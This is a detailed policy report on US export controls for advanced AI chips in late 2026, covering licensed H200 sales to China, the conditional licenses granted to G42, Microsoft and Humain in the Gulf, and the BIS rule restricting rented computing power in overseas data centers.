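China's government worked against these sales before the H200 was on offer. After American lawmakers proposed mandatory features in AI chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but says the questions discouraged customers. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had violated the conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The regulator said Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products, although US export controls required Nvidia to do so.

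Nvidia reports that the Chinese government also encouraged companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data center chips. A Chinese agency has endorsed efficiency standards for chips in new and renovated data centers. Nvidia fears these standards could shut out its products even if the US government allowed their sale. Before BIS published the January rule, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

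By the summer of 2026 Beijing was deciding on imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s on these terms in August, but that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to meet because the US has a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. Hong Kong is one of the few places where a Chinese company could hold an H200 without defying either government, because it counts as part of China for US export licensing but has its own customs border with the mainland.

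About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on US technology. Diplomacy between Trump and Xi had not removed that obstacle a year after the summit that preceded the H200 decision.

### How many chips were approved and how many arrived

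The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on November 19, 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, or about one in four. No public record lists firm orders, so the applications are the closest measure of Chinese companies' demand. They may overstate that demand, because sellers who expect refusals have reason to ask for more.

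The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31 percent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added after their licenses cleared. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received so large a share of the chips sent to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But the records do not show how many of the approved chips each company received.

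Critics doubt that the review was serious. The committee found that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications named two firms that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts", but Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales to either, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Nvidia defended the process, saying that it had taken more than half a year and set strict conditions, and the analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out that officials had approved only about a quarter of the chips. That ratio suggests some restraint on volume but is weaker evidence that officials looked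 closely at the buyers.

Deliveries came late, and the records described the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11. In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26. The company had already taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200s it did not expect to sell.

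Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang had resigned the week before, amid a scandal that increased pressure in Washington over chip smuggling.

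Nvidia has not published how many chips it sold. Assuming each H200 sold for $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia's licensed sales through October would amount to 80,000 to 130,000 chips.

| Measure | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| Nvidia and AMD chips approved in the same period | 879,868 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
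| H200s sold under license through October 2026 | Perhaps 80,000 to 130,000 |
| H200s obtained by major Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each, for several companies |

The estimate from Nvidia's sales is consistent with the reports of about 10,000 chips each for several companies, but not with the Hong Kong stockpile, which would be worth at least $15 billion at the same prices. Nvidia or a distributor may still have owned most of those chips, or the figure Reuters received may be too high.

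### Do sales keep Chinese developers on American technology?

Supporters argue that the sales create a useful dependence on Nvidia. Engineers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so a company with years of CUDA code must rewrite and retest much of it before switching to another chip. Each sale therefore makes the next one more likely and leaves Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers to learn from. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler similarly argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

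The applications support part of this argument, since Chinese companies wanted Nvidia chips in large numbers even while their government was urging them to buy local ones. But the argument also depends on buyers being free to choose, and Beijing would not let them. Chinese officials appear to have understood the dependence much as Huang did, and to have refused the chips because of it.

Dependence also requires a steady supply. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government restricted the H20 and then licensed it, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it, the US government licensed the H200, the Chinese government held most H200s at the border, and Nvidia stopped shipping them. A Chinese company making a multi-year plan for a data center would want a domestic alternative ready, even if it preferred Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says the controls have helped its competitors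 build larger developer communities. This is plausible, but Nvidia has an interest in making the claim, and its report gives no figures to support it.

The argument that Chinese sales pay for American research is weaker. Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, 62 percent more than a year earlier, while by its own account it was effectively shut out of China's data center market. Its net profit in the following quarter was $65.3 billion, so it would have had ample money for research without the $2.4 billion in licensed sales. The argument was stronger in early 2025, when the H20 brought in about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, and it may be stronger for a smaller company such as AMD.

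### Is computing power China's main shortage?

Opponents of the sales argue that China has skilled engineers and publishes strong models but its AI companies lack computing power, so supplying more would quickly lead to better AI, including for the military. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), Mast warned in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" to the Chinese Communist Party. A week later, his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

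Prices suggest that the shortage is real. In October 2026 a Chinese university's procurement results listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000. A mainland quote for a server with eight of the chips had roughly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). One purchase and one quote are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the 3.4 million chips in the applications and with Chinese companies' willingness to rent chips abroad.

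The approved chips would have eased the shortage considerably. 880,000 H200s equal about 5.9 million H20s in total processing performance (TPP). The gain would have been smaller for running models, because the H200's memory is only slightly faster than the H20's.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 is harder to explain if computing power matters as much as opponents of the sales believe. But the government and Chinese AI companies may want different things. A company that lacks chips loses customers this year, while officials may accept a few years of shortage to guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. Officials may also have expected companies to get by with rented chips. Either way, Beijing could agree with American critics that computing power is scarce and still refuse the H200.

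Mast's prediction remains untested because nobody has sold these chips freely in China. The US government approved only about a quarter of the requested chips, and the Chinese government then kept out most of those.

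## Chip licenses for Microsoft, G42 and Humain in the Gulf

In the Gulf, unlike in China, both governments wanted the chip sales, and US officials could ask for concessions that no export rule required. Between 2023 and 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scrapped its Huawei equipment, gave up its Chinese investments and offered to let American officials monitor its data centers. By September 2026 its executives were discussing the sale of a majority stake to American companies.

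US officials gained this bargaining power in October 2023, when BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips going to countries in Group D:4, which then included the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

### What G42 gave up

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Huawei had supplied the company with servers, and a House committee found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

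G42 began cutting its ties to China soon after the license requirement took effect. A representative said that it sold its stakes in the Chinese companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. In December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced that it would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, Fortune (2023) reported. G42 later told American researchers that it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines. The researchers' account, CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, adds that much of the equipment had already lost value, so the concession probably cost G42 less than the stated value.

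G42's exit from Chinese investments is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the stakes had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees, so he still had influence over them. Other Emirati companies kept working with Huawei. One was the state-owned telecoms group e&, which then owned 40 percent of Khazna, the developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE.

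*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes G42's removal of Huawei equipment and sale of its stakes in Chinese companies as voluntary, because its contract with Microsoft did not require them. They were voluntary only in a narrow sense, since G42 would have risked going without Nvidia's chips if it had kept its Huawei servers. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said the United States wanted to change G42's close relationship with Huawei and saw Microsoft as the alternative, according to Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*.

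### The assurance agreement and Microsoft's first license

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

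Microsoft and G42 have not released the text of their agreement, but they have described parts of it. G42 must check who its customers are and keep Chinese firms from using Microsoft's technology to train AI systems. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries, Microsoft executives said in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024).

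The agreement also reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. The surveillance ban addresses a risk unrelated to China. According to CSIS, G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm involved in hacking journalists and activists.

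Enforcement depends heavily on Microsoft, which would have to punish G42, a company it partly owns and relies on for data centers. Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing on the deal and doubted that the safeguards were adequate.

The export license added a second set of restrictions, this one enforced by BIS. In September 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. Axios' sources said that Microsoft had to keep out personnel from Group D:5 countries, anyone working for an organization headquartered in China, and anyone on the Entity List. Nobody could use the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. Renting out computing power still generally didn't require an export license, but BIS could restrict it at this site through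 the license for the chips.

G42 owns the building, but Microsoft runs the chips and cloud software in a closed-off part of it. Model weights are harder to protect, because a thief only needs to copy them. Smith said in 2024 that the deal could eventually involve sending weights to the UAE, but that nobody could yet keep them encrypted while a model was running. One option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area for the chips and weights with its own entry restrictions. The agreement and the first license apparently covered only the systems Microsoft operated, not G42's other AI projects.

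### Tiers and caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

Bargaining over each company separately was slow, and the Biden administration tried to replace much of it with a general system. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No cap for companies based there |
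| 2 | Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | A cap for each country |
| 3 | Group D:5 countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Each Tier 2 country had a cap of 790 million total TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count toward the cap.

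Large data center operators could apply for a special status that exempted them from the country cap. With that status, a company based in Tier 2 could install the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. BIS planned to limit American cloud companies by share instead of by a fixed number. They had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States and at least 75 percent in Tier 1 countries, with no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country.

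Partner governments objected to how they were sorted. Only 10 of the 27 European Union members were in Tier 1, and the European Commission argued that chip sales to the EU were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Chavez reports that key partners could not tell whether Washington had excluded them for political reasons, for technical reasons or because of how they might use the chips. Emirati officials already had a similar complaint about Group D:4, which put the UAE with Pakistan and Yemen. One told the CSIS group that it was unfair to be "grouped with our crazy neighbors". Emirati officials also wanted to know what the UAE would have to do to move up, and they wanted rules that would survive a change of president.

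Companies objected to the caps. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft warned that customers in Tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. The strength of Microsoft's argument depended on how many good chips China could export, and at the time it could export few.

Companies were to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the tiers and caps never limited a shipment.

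### The May 2025 deals

President Trump was touring the Gulf when BIS made that announcement, and his administration went back to negotiating with each country. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments presented plans for an AI campus with 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. G42 provides the land, money and buildings, while OpenAI and other American companies are expected to run the AI systems.

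Under the preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's newest chips a year. According to Chavez, G42 was expected to receive 100,000 of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would receive the other 400,000. The expected conditions included a ban on Chinese technology and personnel, logs of how the chips were used, and a right for US officials to inspect.

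In Saudi Arabia the main buyer was Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Humain planned to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips initially and several hundred thousand over five years. It also announced an investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon's cloud business. Amazon would run the cloud software in that project, but Humain would operate the Nvidia data centers itself. As of October 2025, the partners had published no agreement comparable to the Microsoft one for either Saudi project.

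Fortune (2025) reported that John Moolenaar, a House committee chairman, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any further agreements. He and other critics feared that China could obtain the chips or use them remotely.

### What the US government approved, and for what return

The announcements did not include licenses, which followed months later and for far fewer chips.

| Date | Recipient | Approval |
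|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s |
| October 2025 | American companies such as Oracle | Chips worth billions of dollars |
| November 2025 | G42 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| July 2026 | The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies | No license needed |

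Microsoft published its figures in A100s, an older chip with about a third of the H100's TPP. If it converted by TPP, its two sets of licenses covered the equivalent of about 6,800 and 19,000 H100s. The November approvals were much larger. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so G42 and Humain were each allowed more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed their whole country through 2027. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 chips, far more than the 35,000 it had been allowed.

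G42 had to wait longer than its American partners. The October approvals covered only American companies in the UAE and came after the Emirati government agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The November licenses were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, but the department did not publish these in detail.

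Investment remained part of the deal when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its rules for the UAE in July 2026. BIS noted that the country had reaffirmed its promise of "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, but *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives no amount. The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and says it is ahead of schedule.

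The UAE receives assets for its money and may profit from them, whereas Nvidia gets nothing back for the 25 percent tariff it pays on H200s bound for China. The arrangement also avoids the question of whether it is an unconstitutional export tax, since nobody pays a duty. But it gives American companies that want Gulf capital a reason to lobby for looser licenses, and Chavez warns that such funding could influence US export decisions.

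Democrats have alleged a more direct conflict of interest. A report by the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee describes how people and entities affiliated with the UAE invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration. Sheikh Tahnoon backed the investment, which gave them almost a majority stake. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, denied that the investment had bought access to chips, arguing that the United States wanted to export them anyway. No investigation has established a link, but the timing makes it harder to know whether officials judged the security conditions on their merits.

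### Monitoring and deliveries in 2026

G42 runs its licensed chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a separate computing area with screened staff, restricted access and continuous logs. In February 2026 it promised to go further. Helberg told Congress that G42 would use cryptographic tracking and build a "common operating picture", a shared view that would let American officials check who was using its clusters. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes him as promising policymakers "total transparency". That promise was premature, because after a meeting on March 26 the State Department said the Regulated Technology Environment was already operational but G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the shared view, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

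Peng Xiao said in January that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. The site then came under military threat from Iran, which was at war with the United States. An Nvidia executive said in October that the company's plans for the region had not changed, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026).

Humain announced another project with Nvidia that month, with about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The first phase was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) found that analysts expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts after Jensen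 Huang's resignation, but saw a risk that Washington would approve further exports more slowly. Neither these plans nor the license totals show how many chips are running in the Gulf.

### License-free chips until April 2027

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Group D:4 to A:5, a group of trusted partners that includes South Korea and many European countries. BIS cited the UAE's support in the war with Iran. It kept the license requirement for chips and exempted only shipments whose final recipient and users are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, G42 and Core42, and the local operations of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati state-owned companies do not qualify as government agencies. Saudi Arabia received no such exemption, so Humain still needs licenses.

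G42 and Core42's permission expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise, while the American companies have no such deadline. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

The July rule changed what BIS could demand of G42 and when. Unlike the November license, it adds no specific security or reporting conditions for G42's new purchases. BIS has to rely on G42's own controls, on general bans, such as those on weapons and military intelligence uses, and on the possibility that G42 will lose its place on the list. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some commentary on the change as "inaccurate". *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports the company's view that the change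 would improve security.

The deadline has led G42 to consider changing its ownership. In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* notes that it had made no final decision. Microsoft's minority stake and board seat had not been enough to secure permanent access. An operator planning a campus that will take years to build has good reason to make concessions for that access, but G42 would have to give up control of the company.

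### Steering partners away from Huawei

Two other policies discourage foreign companies from mixing American and Chinese technology. On May 13, 2025, the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software or had them made on American equipment, without the necessary license. An existing rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item they know was involved in an export violation. A data center in Abu Dhabi could therefore break US law by running Ascend chips it had bought from Huawei, even if no American company took part in the sale.

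The guidance named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then removed that phrase and warned of a risk instead. MOFCOM threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the guidance. A Gulf company that turns down Ascend chips is therefore safer if it cites price or performance as the reason. G42 had given up Huawei in the hope of getting something in return, but the guidance offers no reward and relies on the fear of penalties.

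The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes exports of complete packages of American technology, from chips and data center equipment to models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose a package for a particular market, and the government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing. The companies still need any required export licenses. A country that buys the whole package would have to replace or adapt several parts of it at once to switch to a Chinese supplier. Chavez found that the order left most oversight questions open, including who would monitor the systems once they were running.

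### Leakage, offshoring and American oversight

Critics of the Gulf deals worry about leakage, meaning that China gets the chips, the model weights or the use of the computing power. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data center, but they have a harder time seeing who is using them remotely. The Chip Security Act, one of several bills before Congress in November 2026, would require a way to verify where chips are. That would help against smuggling but not against a Chinese customer who rents the chips through an intermediary.

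The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data center and found no evidence against the companies' claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards. They doubted that such standards would stop a determined foreign intelligence service, whether the data center was in the UAE or the United States. Another difficulty is that sites can grow after officials review them. Chavez describes how an operator with 100,000 licensed chips might add a few thousand more, then extra power, then another building, until the site was far larger.

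Offshoring would be a concern even if nothing leaked. If a large share of advanced computing power moves to the Gulf, the Saudi and Emirati monarchies will control the land, buildings and electricity that American AI companies need. In a dispute, Washington could stop new chip shipments but could not easily remove the chips already there. The plan for the UAE's imports limits this risk somewhat, because American companies would operate four-fifths of the chips. The Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit would have addressed the risk directly, and the administration has published no replacement.

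Supporters reply that the conditions draw partners into a system that Americans oversee. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that clear standards encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. Microsoft executives told the CSIS group that approving their chips would "lock" the UAE into American technology, because switching to Huawei later would be so difficult. The researchers were skeptical, since G42 has the engineers to work with several kinds of chip and was already buying from Cerebras and Qualcomm. But both suppliers are American, so US export controls would still apply if G42 left Nvidia for either.

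G42 removed Huawei's equipment, accepted restrictions on its customers and built a monitored computing area, and it probably would have done little of this without the license requirement. The evidence that the requirement influenced Humain is weaker, because Humain runs its own Nvidia data centers under conditions that are not public. Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they were willing to break with China in AI mainly because of America's technological lead, so they would have less reason to accept American terms if China could supply good chips in large numbers.

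## The November 2026 rule on renting chips in overseas data centers

In the Gulf, Microsoft and G42 needed licenses for their chips, so US officials could require them to keep Chinese customers out. Before November 2026, data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia generally needed no license unless their owners were Chinese, so they faced no such requirement. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent hundreds of them in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

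BIS issued a rule to close this gap, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for any overseas data center that supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 758 H100s. It also requires a license for most chip shipments to five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users.

### Why Chinese companies rented abroad

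For most AI work, renting a chip is nearly as good as owning it, because the developer can take home the finished model. BIS controlled exports of chips but, under its 2009 and 2014 opinions, did not control the supply of computing power over a network. If a Malaysian company bought the chips and kept them in Malaysia, a Chinese company could rent them without receiving anything that needed a license.

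Mustaffa (2026) writes in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Chinese companies reportedly turned to Southeast Asia for this reason after the 2022 chip controls. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers that they leased from non-Chinese owners. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up.

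In August 2026, the Chinese government gave companies another reason to use overseas data centers when it required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their US-licensed H200 chips outside mainland China.

Malaysia gained the most visible business from this demand. Its data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved. American companies account for part of this investment, and there is no public figure for how much of the capacity serves Chinese customers.

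### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that was building a large data center in Kota Tinggi, Johor, in October 2026. Officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and that in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

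On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a license for anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion but did not say that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. BIS used similar reasoning against AMD's Chinese partner in 2019. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

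Press allegations go much further than the joint statement. The Information has linked Alice Huang to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) mentions a reported allegation that she spied for Beijing. The joint statement does not mention espionage and gives no figure for Megaspeed's chips.

Renting chips to Chinese customers would not by itself have broken US rules, but Megaspeed would have needed a license to send the chips into China. Since November 2023, BIS has also required a license to buy them for a company whose ultimate parent is in China. The Entity List notice gives "7Road International" as another name for two of the listed companies. 7Road is a Chinese games company from which Megaspeed reportedly split in 2023. US officials have not said publicly whether Megaspeed's ownership is part of their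 case.

The investigation became a political problem in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after disclosures that included his relationship with Alice Huang. BIS released the remote access rule the following week, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* notes. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23, hours before the Megaspeed listing. Lawyers and reporters had long expected such a rule, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than whether it was issued.

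BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

### When a data center now needs a license

The main provision, a new section of the EAR (§ 744.24), restricts chips according to what a data center will do with them, but does not declare computing power itself to be an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.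 Indirect access counts, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by renting to a middleman who serves Chinese customers.

The requirement covers chips under 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), computers under 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology. It applies to overseas data centers in any country, whether the operator is American or foreign. But because it applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, it apparently does not cover a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States.

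In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server dealer who sells thousands of chips to a new company in Johor with no visible customers would take a legal risk by not asking who will use them. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether people in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control them.

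A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the US measure of computing power. The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B200, whose TPP is about 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The limit is fixed in TPP, so it will correspond to fewer chips as chips improve.

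A Chinese developer could still train a large model while staying below the limit. With 757 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100, DeepSeek could have trained its V3 model in about five months, instead of the two months it took on its own cluster. But V3 dates from December 2024, and a company trying to match the best models of late 2026 would need far more computing power.

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", so operators cannot get around the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several connected buildings. Linked data centers are sites that operate as one by pooling their hardware over a network, dividing the work among themselves and keeping copies of the same data. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from those that serve everyone else. It also calls the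 way BIS adds up computing power one of the main points on which industry should comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

The license requirement can arise long after delivery. Under the EAR, a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country can count as a transfer, even if the item does not move. If a data center bought its chips for a local bank and later wants to give a Chinese company access above the limit, it needs a license first. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, has to apply, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

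BIS also removed the *de minimis* exemption for these cases, so a foreign product can be subject to the EAR even if US parts make up less than the usual 25 percent of its value. For example, if anyone in the supply chain knows that a large foreign-built system will provide remote access above the limit, a company can no longer argue that the system is exempt because US-origin processors make up only a fifth of its value.

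### The exception for recommendation algorithms

The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shopper sees or the videos in a social media feed. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other uses of advanced chips. ByteDance could therefore probably use chips in Malaysia to run TikTok's recommendations without reaching the limit, but not to train a large language model.

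This exception looks hard to police. Chips that rank videos by day can train a language model at night, and the operator usually sees only that they are busy. An operator that relies on the exception would want a contract that limits what the tenant runs and enough logging to check that the tenant complies. Tenants may object to the logging because it could reveal their trade secrets.

### Ninety days for existing providers

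Some data centers were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date. If they do not, they "face future export restrictions".

This unusual penalty may exist because BIS may have no export or transfer to which it can attach a license requirement when an existing tenant keeps using the same chips. BIS can still refuse the operator its next shipment or put it on the Entity List, and either would badly hurt a company that has to replace its chips every few years.

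BIS will review applications for chip rentals under § 744.24 case by case, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial when it applies to buy the same chips. Renting therefore still has a better chance of approval than buying, even though BIS wrote the rule to treat the two more alike.

### The five-country requirement

Under a second part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, no matter who uses them. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

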